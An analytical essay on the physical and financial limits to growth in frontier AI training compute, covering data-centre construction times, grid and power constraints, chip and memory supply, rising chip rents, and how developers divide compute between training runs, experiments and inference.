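The best-known exception to the lead-time estimates is Colossus, the cluster of more than 100,000 H100 chips that xAI built to train Grok 3. Construction took 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. Edelman and Ho themselves mention it as a reason for doubt. This single project shows how quickly a site costing a few billion dollars can be built, but it is weaker evidence about sites ten times as large.

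Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a data centre drawing one gigawatt of power, about as much as a million US homes, takes about 2.1 years to build. This period runs from the first visible land clearing or construction, which researchers date from satellite images and permits, until the site can draw a gigawatt. Epoch AI cautions that images and permits can lag behind events, and some of the dates are projections.

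This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Edelman and Ho allow two to three years for a site of this size, and their period also includes planning before construction and training afterwards. Their estimate looks slightly too long.

The schedule for Hyperion, their main example of a slow project, has changed more. They expected it to open in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after it began. Epoch AI now expects the site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, about three years after it first appears in the timeline. That date could still slip, but so far Meta's plans have sped up, contrary to the forecast.

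Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling time of nine months for the leading systems of earlier years. If longer lead times were already slowing the largest projects, the doubling time should have lengthened rather than shortened.

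Better chips account for part of this growth. Power capacity tracks physical construction more closely, and the record for it has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. That is 2.3x a year, which is still very fast for buildings and electrical equipment.

Planned sites suggest that the record will grow more slowly from here:

| Site | Owner | Date | Capacity (H100-equivalents) |
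|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | September 2024 | 100,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | June 2025 | 300,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | March 2026 | 690,000 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | July 2026 (expected) | 1.1 million |
| Goodnight | Google | October 2027 (expected) | 2.0 million |
| Hyperion | Meta | January 2028 (expected) | 3.7 million |

These figures come from Epoch AI's timeline of June 2026. Growth from 1.1 million to 3.7 million in eighteen months is a doubling every ten months. On the earlier trend, the record would reach about 5.2 million by January 2028, so Hyperion would arrive three or four months late. Since a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, most sites that could set a record in 2027 should already be visible from above. But companies can still expand existing sites. By November 2026, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.5 million.

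A developer can also avoid the longest lead times by building many sites at once. Ten $15 billion data centres can take no longer to build than one if enough workers, equipment and power are available. Google has 17 sites in Epoch AI's timeline, and 15 of them stay at or below 330,000 H100-equivalents throughout. Anthropic uses at least six sites with several owners. Lead times at this scale therefore depend less on the size of one developer's stock than on resources that every developer competes for, such as chip production and electricity.

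### Power and grid connections

Edelman and Ho's table includes power plants but not the wait for a grid connection, which has since become one of the main causes of delay. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, twice their present consumption. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the IEA's warning that the expansion is straining grids and disrupting equipment supplies.

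The strain is worst where companies most want to build. Jiemian News reported from the same outlook that, in some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak. The IEA counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*), which is roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom.

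The projected doubling is poor evidence about AI spending. It comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies, as Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) notes, and it covers every kind of data centre. It implies growth of about 15% a year, whereas electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

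The agency's investment figure also looks low. It expects about $4 trillion of data-centre investment by 2030, after $565 billion in 2025. If that total covers 2026 to 2030, investment would grow only about 12% a year. In April, the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* had estimated that capex at five large technology companies would grow 75% in 2026.

Queues for grid connections are better evidence of a constraint. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects were stalled in them worldwide. This total includes wind and solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so most of it may be unrelated to AI. The agency estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term. Much of the delay therefore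 comes from rules and procedures, which governments could change faster than companies can build power lines.

Some American developers bypass the queue by generating electricity on site, usually from natural gas. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) counts 47 gigawatts of such projects for US data centres. But they then have to wait for turbines, and orders of gas turbines for data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The IEA thinks that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power could supply data centres worldwide, so it evidently expects much of the planned American capacity to be delayed or never built.

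Shortages of skilled labour and equipment, along with local opposition, also threaten data center projects, even those backed by the largest technology companies (Martucci, 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*). Goldman Sachs predicted that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity would come online. After the US midterm elections in November, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

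An alarming share of the capacity companies have announced is at risk, but that does not by itself imply slower growth. The 191 gigawatts at risk are almost four times the capacity of the 93 AI sites in the IEA's count, so many of the plans were probably never firm. And if half of all planned capacity went unbuilt every year, the capacity built would still grow at the same rate as the plans.

Likewise, if every site opened a year late, growth would pause for a year and then resume at its old pace. Growth slows for longer only if the delays keep lengthening. Suppose power capacity on order grows 2.3x a year, the same rate as the record for a single site, and each year's orders take three months longer to fill than the previous year's. Capacity in operation would then grow about 1.95x a year.

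Build times have shown no clear sign of lengthening. In November 2025, Epoch AI found that gigawatt sites could take two years or less, and its estimate a year later was 2.1 years. However, this measure starts when construction does, so it excludes any years a company spends waiting for a grid connection before it clears the land.

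## The supply of AI chips and the frontier developers' share of it

Frontier developers have expanded their computing faster than the chip industry has expanded its output. This was possible because they started with a modest share of the world's AI chips and could take chips that would otherwise have gone to other users. As their share approaches the whole supply, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's, which depends on a few steps in chip manufacturing that are hard to expand.

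### How much of the world's AI compute developers use

Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about how long chips take to reach a data centre and start running after they are sold. Chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of that year, of which about 16 million were operating if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

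In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for five developers. The last column assumes a world total of 16 million:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
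| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38%. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems for social media and advertising, smaller developers' models, and cloud customers' workloads. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how they divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses.

OpenAI's figure is better supported, because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power capacity roughly tripled each year, and newer chips do more calculations per watt, so compute grew about 4x a year. The world's stock of AI compute grew about 3x in 2025. Anthropic probably grew even faster than OpenAI, but You cautions that there is too little evidence for stable trend lines.

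### Why a rising share runs out

If developers' compute and the world's compute each grow at a constant rate, the developers' share follows

*share after t years = share today × (developers' growth ÷ world growth)ᵗ*

In You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. Their share therefore rises by a factor of 4/3 each year. It doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) = 2.4 years and reaches 80% in 4.8 years, in late 2030.

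Other users would feel the squeeze earlier. Their compute stops growing altogether once the developers' share reaches

*(world growth − 1) ÷ (developers' growth − 1)*

which is two-thirds in this example. After that, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep quadrupling their compute only if Google, Meta and everyone else had less compute each year. Starting from 20% at the end of 2025, the timing depends heavily on the two growth rates:

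| Developers' growth | World growth | Share reaches 40% | Others' compute stops growing | Share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 2.4 years | 4.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 4x | 2.6x | 1.6 years | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 3x | 2.6x | 4.8 years | 9.7 years | 9.7 years |

The second row may be closest to present conditions. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put annual growth in compute capacity at 2.6x. If that rate held and the two developers kept quadrupling their compute each year, other users' compute would stop growing in spring 2028.

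Once the frontier developers' share of AI chips can rise no further, their compute would grow about 2.5x a year, in line with recent chip sales, instead of 4x. If price-performance kept improving 1.49x a year, their spending on compute would grow about 1.7x a year, down from 3x to 4x recently.

To keep quadrupling their compute, the developers would need the whole industry's compute to quadruple. That would require capex to grow 2.7x a year (4 divided by 1.49). From $1 trillion, AI capex would reach $2.7 trillion after one year, $7.2 trillion after two and $19 trillion after three, about a sixth of present world GDP. According to You, capex would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which he thinks would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

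The developers may also find the last part of the headroom hard to get, because cloud companies have committed much of the remaining compute to other customers under long contracts. A developer can pay another company to give up its compute, as Anthropic did when it rented xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. But that deal moved compute between two frontier developers, so their combined share did not change.

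For now, OpenAI and Anthropic are securing capacity quickly. Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips, has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing for the two developers by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Together they had about 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so this deal alone would increase their capacity sevenfold in three years, or 1.9x a year. The first $35 billion of financing is for one gigawatt. At that price, 20 gigawatts would need $700 billion, so the plan depends on the same investors and lenders as the rest of the build-out.

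### World sales of computing power

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew 6x in 2023 and has grown 2.5x a year since. The slowdown followed a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. These sales now double every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Hyperscaler capex is growing 1.7x a year and price-performance 1.49x, which multiply to the same 2.5x. The match is partly luck, since capex also pays for buildings and power equipment, but it suggests that growth in the world's compute would slow soon after growth in capex did.

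The stock of installed compute grew faster than sales in 2025, about 3x against 2.7x. This is a temporary effect of the 2023 surge, which left a stock made up mostly of recent purchases. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock's growth will settle at that rate too, and developers will use up their headroom sooner than in You's example.

Sales may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI found some evidence of this in October 2026, but it was not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

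Later results suggest that the slowdown was a lull. Rubin brought in almost $20 billion in the following quarter, and NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier. Broadcom's shipments of Google's in-house chips doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

Nvidia has also raised its forecast of revenue growth for its 2028 fiscal year, which covers most of calendar 2027, from 70% to about 75%. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved 45% a year since 2023, before adjusting for inflation. Multiplying 1.75 by 1.45 again gives growth in computing power of about 2.5x. The forecast implies no slowdown in 2027, provided that performance per dollar keeps improving at that rate.

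### Logic dies, memory and packaging

An AI chip combines parts from several factories. The logic die does the calculations. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it by printing circuits on silicon wafers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Memory companies such as SK Hynix and Micron stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the logic die quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the logic die and the memory stacks on a shared base. Virtually all high-end AI chips use TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS.

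Some of these inputs have been much scarcer than others. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Chip designers could in principle get about eight times as many logic dies by outbidding makers of phones and other electronics. But they already used nearly all the packaging capacity and HBM, so their supply of those inputs could grow only as fast as suppliers added capacity.

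Suppliers have added capacity quickly:

| Input | Growth in 2025 | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity | 1.9x | 1.4x to 1.9x in 2026, over 1.6x by 2027 |
| HBM, by sales value | 1.9x | no comparable forecast |
| Advanced logic wafers (3 and 5 nanometre) | 1.5x | 1.7x a year from 2026 to 2028, newest processes only |

The 2025 rates follow from the supply data in Epoch AI's chip component estimates. Epoch AI's sources put TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2026 at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, while TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reports an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000. TrendForce expects the packaging shortfall to narrow from around 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026 and to ease further in 2027.

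Packaging is the easiest of the three to expand because it does not need EUV machines. These cost more than $150 million each, TrendForce notes, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. Lithography may therefore become the tighter limit once packaging catches up. TSMC's most advanced established process, 3 nanometres, was already in short supply in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. TSMC plans to expand capacity for its newest processes by 70% a year, TrendForce reports, but these start from a small base, so total advanced capacity will grow more slowly.

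Memory was probably the scarcest input by late 2026. Suppliers can make more high-bandwidth memory by converting production lines for ordinary memory, but this leaves less ordinary memory, which servers also need. In a single quarter, Nvidia's purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, and 王 reports that the increase came mainly from multi-year memory contracts. Given its market power, Nvidia would have little reason to commit so far ahead if it expected memory to become plentiful soon.

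These physical rates are well below 2.5x, so better chip designs have to make up the difference. If packaging capacity grows 1.8x a year, computing power can grow 2.5x only if each packaged wafer yields 1.4x as much computing as the year before. If packaging capacity grows 1.6x, each wafer has to yield nearly 1.6x as much. Part of the gains from chip design have come from making chips larger, which does little to relieve the shortage because larger chips each use more wafer area and packaging.

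### The 2024 study of limits to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether the physical inputs to training would allow compute to keep growing 4x a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each constraint would permit:

| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
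| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits how fast a model can be trained, because training steps must run in sequence and each takes some minimum time however many chips share the work. The study concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. It projected that power would be the first binding constraint, followed by chips.

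So far, chip supply is well ahead of what that run requires. Epoch AI calculated that the run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, the total supply would have to be about 100 million. About 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them that year. If sales grow 2.5x a year, the total will pass 50 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million in autumn 2027. Even if yearly sales stopped growing after 2026, the total would still pass 100 million in mid-2028, ignoring chips that wear out.

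The study underestimated how fast manufacturers would expand. It assumed that production of advanced wafers would grow 5% to 20% a year, but output grew about 50% in 2025. Part of that increase may have come from fuller use of existing factories, which can happen only once. Packaging capacity grew close to the top of the assumed range of 30% to 100%. The study's central estimate was that the best-supplied company would have about 10 gigawatts of AI data centres in the United States by 2030. In an internal forecast that You cites, OpenAI projects that it will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts worldwide in 2027.

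However, chips have spread across more users than the study's central case assumed. OpenAI's share is 11%, near the bottom of the study's range of 10% to 40% for one developer. At that share, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require a world total of about 180 million H100-equivalents, which would be reached in spring 2028 with sales growth of 2.5x. The developer would also have to set aside all its other work to do the run then, so the realistic date is later.

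The predicted order of constraints has not clearly held either. Packaging and memory limited chip production in 2025, before a general power shortage did. By November 2026 both kinds of limit mattered. Memory was still scarce. According to 王, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that when the company schedules a shipment, it checks that the customer's building can take the equipment and that the project is funded.

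The study covered only what was technically feasible, not whether anyone would pay for it. The physical limits it described now look less restrictive for this decade than they did in 2024, which makes the financial limits more important.

### When spending grows and compute does not keep up

A shortage of chips can raise their price, and spending is then no longer a good guide to compute. A developer that triples its budget over a year would get 4.5x as much compute if each dollar bought 1.49x as much as a year earlier, but only 2.3x as much if the same compute cost 30% more.

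Rental prices for AI chips rose in 2026. You (2026) reported in May that hourly prices had gone up about 30% that year, and he considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). In November, Kress said that customers were renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, and that rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch.

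Nvidia benefits from the impression that its chips hold their value, and "up to twice" describes the most extreme renewals. Market data show less dramatic changes and are not very consistent, so the direction of the change is much better established than its size. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

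Even the lower figure makes a large difference to training costs. At $2 an hour, the 400 million chip-hours estimated for Grok 4 cost $800 million. At $2.74 they would cost $1.1 billion, so the record cost of a training run could rise 37% without any increase in compute.

Rising chip rents also make the amortised cost estimates for training runs less reliable. Those estimates assume that a chip loses 28% of its value in its first year, but in a shortage an old chip can rent for more than it did when new. An owner who trains on the chip gives up that rent, so the amortised cost understates the full cost of the run.

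The hardware has also become more expensive to make. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) reports that higher component prices account for about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion of capex for its 2026 fiscal year. About 13% of that spending therefore buys no additional computing. Meta raised its 2026 capex range by $10 billion, also citing higher component prices.

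Component costs alone need not raise chip prices much. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue as gross profit, so memory makes up at most about 16% of what a customer pays. If memory doubled in price and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, its chips would cost at most about 16% more. How much Nvidia charges in a shortage could matter more. Rising costs have already led the company to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

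TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to grow more than 90% in 2027, to nearly $920 billion, while server shipments grow almost 36%, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The average server would then cost about 41% more. Some of that increase pays for better machines, since a new server can do far more calculations than an old one. Price-performance would worsen only if performance per server rose by less than 41%.

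Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in the year to July 2026, mainly because the company sold more of them. Higher prices contributed less, which is some evidence against the idea that AI revenue growth is mostly inflation.

We can't yet tell from the published price-performance trend how far spending and compute have diverged. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, so its estimate of 1.49x improvement a year excludes the 2026 price rises. The series also tracks purchase prices, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips.

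Competition for a fixed supply of chips may widen the gap between growth in spending and growth in compute as the developers' share rises. They can outbid the users who value chips least at a fairly low price, but to gain more they have to outbid users willing to pay more. The effect would reverse if supply caught up. If packaging and memory became plentiful in 2027 and rents fell, growth in training spending could slow while training compute kept growing at its old pace.

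## The division of computing between training and other uses

A developer's total spending on computing can keep growing while its largest training run gets no bigger. OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI concluded that the final run behind GPT-5 used less compute than the one behind GPT-4.5. The largest run can also grow when total spending does not, if the developer cuts back on other uses of computing.

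### One run's share of the total

The cost of a run can be written as

*run cost = total compute spending × share given to that run*

Spending on a developer's largest training run equals its compute bill multiplied by the run's share of that bill, so the growth rates of the bill and the share add when measured in orders of magnitude (OOM). OpenAI's compute bill has grown about 3x a year, or 0.477 OOM. For its largest run to grow 3.5x a year, or 0.544 OOM, the run's share would have to rise by 0.067 OOM, or 17%, a year. Anthropic's bill grows 4x a year, so its largest run could grow 3.5x a year even if the run's share fell by an eighth each year.

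A developer's largest training run cannot take more than 100% of its total computing spending, so spending on the run cannot grow faster than the total for long. It can grow more slowly than the total indefinitely, because its share can keep shrinking toward zero. A lasting slowdown in total spending will therefore eventually slow the largest run, but fast growth in the total does not guarantee that spending on the run will also grow fast.

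If the number of chips is steady over the year, the share has two parts:

*share = fraction of the developer's chips in the run × (length in months ÷ 12)*

A run that occupies a quarter of the chips for four months takes a twelfth of the year's computing.

GPT-4.5 is the best documented case at a leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric mean of each range gives about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million, or 6% of the roughly $6.8 billion that OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. The share is higher, about 10%, when estimated from chip counts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those levels would have supplied 1.9 billion chip-hours over the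 year.

xAI seems to have given Grok 4 a larger share. The run needed an estimated 400 million chip-hours. Even if xAI had operated 300,000 H100-equivalents for a full year, more than its largest site had in early 2025, that would have been 15% of its capacity. Some of the rise in record costs between GPT-4 and Grok 4 may therefore reflect a smaller company's willingness to concentrate its computing on one model, and that kind of growth cannot continue for long.

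### What companies have disclosed

Four companies have revealed enough, on purpose or through leaks, for researchers to divide up their compute spending:

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share | Final runs as share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | unknown |
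| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

The spending figures for the last three companies come from Epoch AI. The final column comes from Denain and Wu, who used a full year of spending for MiniMax and Z.ai. These two Chinese developers listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required them to publish detailed accounts. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the models each had released and compared it with R&D compute spending from one quarter earlier, because developers pay for a model before they release it.

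The result for MiniMax depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, a video generator that accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively less on experiments, since they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't.

OpenAI's figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the research figure. Assuming three years would lower the final runs' share from 9.6% to about 8%, so the conclusion that experiments and other research took most of the money is fairly safe.

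These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the cost, because experiments leave chips idle more often when jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them.

Anthropic's stock-market filing gives compute spending as a single total for all uses, so it does not show how much went to training. Compute is the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against $11.6 billion of revenue, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Sacra cautions in its company profile, *Anthropic*, that this total does not establish a profit margin on inference.

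The total does rule out some possibilities. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, inference would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the whole compute bill of $9.9 billion. Inference must have become cheaper relative to revenue, but how much cheaper makes a great difference to the estimate of R&D spending:

| Inference cost per dollar of revenue | R&D compute, third quarter of 2026 | R&D share of compute | Implied growth in R&D compute since 2025 |
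|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $6.5 billion | 66% | 5.1x a year |
| 30 cents | $4.8 billion | 48% | 3.9x a year |
| 40 cents | $3.1 billion | 31% | 2.7x a year |

The same accounts are thus compatible with a training budget that is growing faster than the long-run trend or considerably slower.

### Growth in inference

By 2030, running AI models will take more computing than developing them, according to an Epoch AI projection that Miller (2026) describes in *The Future of AI*. This shift would slow growth in training only modestly. If R&D fell from 60% of a developer's compute spending in 2025 to 50% in 2030, its share would shrink by less than 4% a year. If total compute spending grew 4x a year, R&D spending would still grow about 3.9x a year. Even if R&D's share fell to 20%, its spending would grow 3.2x a year.

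The date of the crossover also depends on whose computing is counted. Cloud companies run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own customers, and the developers' compute bills generally don't include this use. Epoch AI estimates that including it would add roughly 25% to each developer's computing at the end of 2025. That would lower R&D's share of Anthropic's computing from 60% to about 48%, so inference may already use more computing than R&D at Anthropic.

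A sudden shift would matter more than this slow drift. When demand jumps and chips are scarce, a developer may have to choose within a quarter between serving customers and starting a large training run. If total computing grew 4x in a year while R&D's share halved, R&D computing would grow only 2x.

### How long a run should last

Developers have also increased training compute by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it appeared. Training time grew about 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. Longer runs raise the amortised cost of training but not the purchase cost of the hardware.

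This source of growth has an economic limit, because chips and training methods keep improving while a run is under way. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms become 3x as efficient and hardware delivers 1.35x as much computing per dollar. At those rates, a dollar spent on training achieves about twice as much after a six-month wait and about 4x as much after a year.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model in a year. It could buy chips now and train for twelve months, or wait six months, buy better chips for the same money and train for six months with better methods. If the better chips and methods make each month of training twice as effective, the two models will be about equally good, but waiting lets the developer use its money for something else for the first six months.

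If L is the length of the run in years, the result at a fixed release date is proportional to

*L × (3 × 1.35)⁻ᴸ*

The first factor is the gain from training for longer, and the second is the loss from starting earlier with worse chips and methods. The product is greatest when L = 1 ÷ ln(4.05) = 0.72 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. The 90% interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If the trend continues, training time will reach the limit around May 2027. The interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may already have reached the limit.

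The gains from a longer run shrink gradually as it approaches the limit. Extending a run from 6 months to 8.6 months uses 43% more chip-time but increases effective compute by only 6%, so a developer short of chips might well stop earlier. Growing budgets are another reason to delay starting a run. If the formula included spending growth of 3.5x a year, the best length would fall to 4.5 months. Epoch AI leaves this out because it believes engineers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress.

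If training runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x, and growth in run costs from 3.5x to 2.5x. These figures assume that runs have been lengthening by 1.4x a year, which accounts for about a fifth of compute growth at 5x. Epoch AI finds that longer runs have accounted for a third of compute growth since 2018, which would make the effect larger. The two estimates cover different periods, and the smaller one is easier to reconcile with current growth rates.

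Developers could compensate by using more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run across several sites. To keep run costs growing 3.5x a year, they would have to increase spending on the chips in the largest run by 3.5x a year, up from 2.5x now. They would then reach the limits on construction and chip supply sooner.

### What counts as one run

These calculations assume that a training run has a clear beginning and end. This was roughly true when nearly all the compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large dataset. Developers now also spend heavily on post-training, which adapts the pre-trained model. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that succeeded.

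Generating those attempts requires running the model, so reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, warns that if companies expand this use of inference, policymakers may know less about what the most advanced models can do. It also makes cost estimates less certain, because an outsider who sees a busy cluster cannot tell whether it is serving customers, producing training data or training a model.

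Reinforcement learning also makes each calculation more expensive, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in an appendix. At the middle of each range, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs two to seven times as much as one of pre-training. As developers shift towards reinforcement learning, a training run can therefore cost more than any earlier run without using more compute.

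Post-training seems to be why OpenAI's largest run shrank in 2025. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to scale post-training productively, and that market pressure discouraged it from spending longer on GPT-5. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had solved this problem. GPT-6 has since been released, but the prediction remains untested because there is no public estimate of the model's training compute.

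Continued training raises a different problem. A developer can keep improving one base model for years and release several versions of it, and measured spending growth then depends on whether each update counts as a separate run. Epoch AI could only guess that minor updates to GPT-4o took between 1% and 100% of the original model's compute. Suppose a developer trains a base model for $500 million and then makes four updates at $150 million each. The record for spending on a single run stays at $500 million if each update counts separately, but rises to $1.1 billion if all the training behind the latest version counts as one run.

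The limit on run length is also weaker for continued training, because it is based on the assumption that a run must keep the methods it started with. If engineers can change methods and add chips partway through, they lose less by starting early. A model could then train for well over nine months without wasting much compute, although some improvements, such as a new model architecture, may still require a fresh start.

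Developers may also prefer many mid-sized runs to one giant run. Epoch AI projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP across the whole field would rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030, or at least 2.1x a year. If the number of large runs doubles each year, total spending on them has to double just to keep their average cost constant. The cost of the most expensive run could still rise faster than the average, but if it stayed flat under these conditions, that would be weak evidence that developers had run short of money or chips.

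### Moving compute into training

Final training runs use only a small share of computing, so developers could postpone a slowdown by giving them a larger share. Edelman and Ho estimate that this could allow one or two more years of 5x growth in training compute.

The evidence on shares supports that estimate. Suppose a developer were willing to put half its chips into one run for 8.6 months. The run would take 36% of a year's computing, compared with the 6% to 10% that GPT-4.5 took. If the largest run grows 5x a year and total compute grows by a smaller factor h, the run's share reaches 36% after

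*years = ln(36% ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(5 ÷ h)*

| Growth in total compute | From a 10% share | From a 6% share |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 5.7 years | 8.0 years |
| 3x a year | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 2x a year | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |
| 1.5x a year | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

Reallocation could thus hide a mild slowdown in total compute for several years, but a severe one for only a year or two. After that, the largest run could grow no faster than total compute. In the third row, the largest run's growth would drop from 5x a year to 2x all at once, so its slowdown would come later and be sharper than the one in total compute.

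The compute for a much larger final training run would have to come from experiments or from serving customers. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion of its 2024 R&D compute budget on work other than final runs. A third of that would have paid for a run almost four times as expensive as GPT-4.5. But developers find better methods through experiments, and a giant run with poor methods can produce a worse model than a smaller run with good ones. OpenAI spent more on R&D while training GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which suggests that it valued experiments more than a larger final run at the time.

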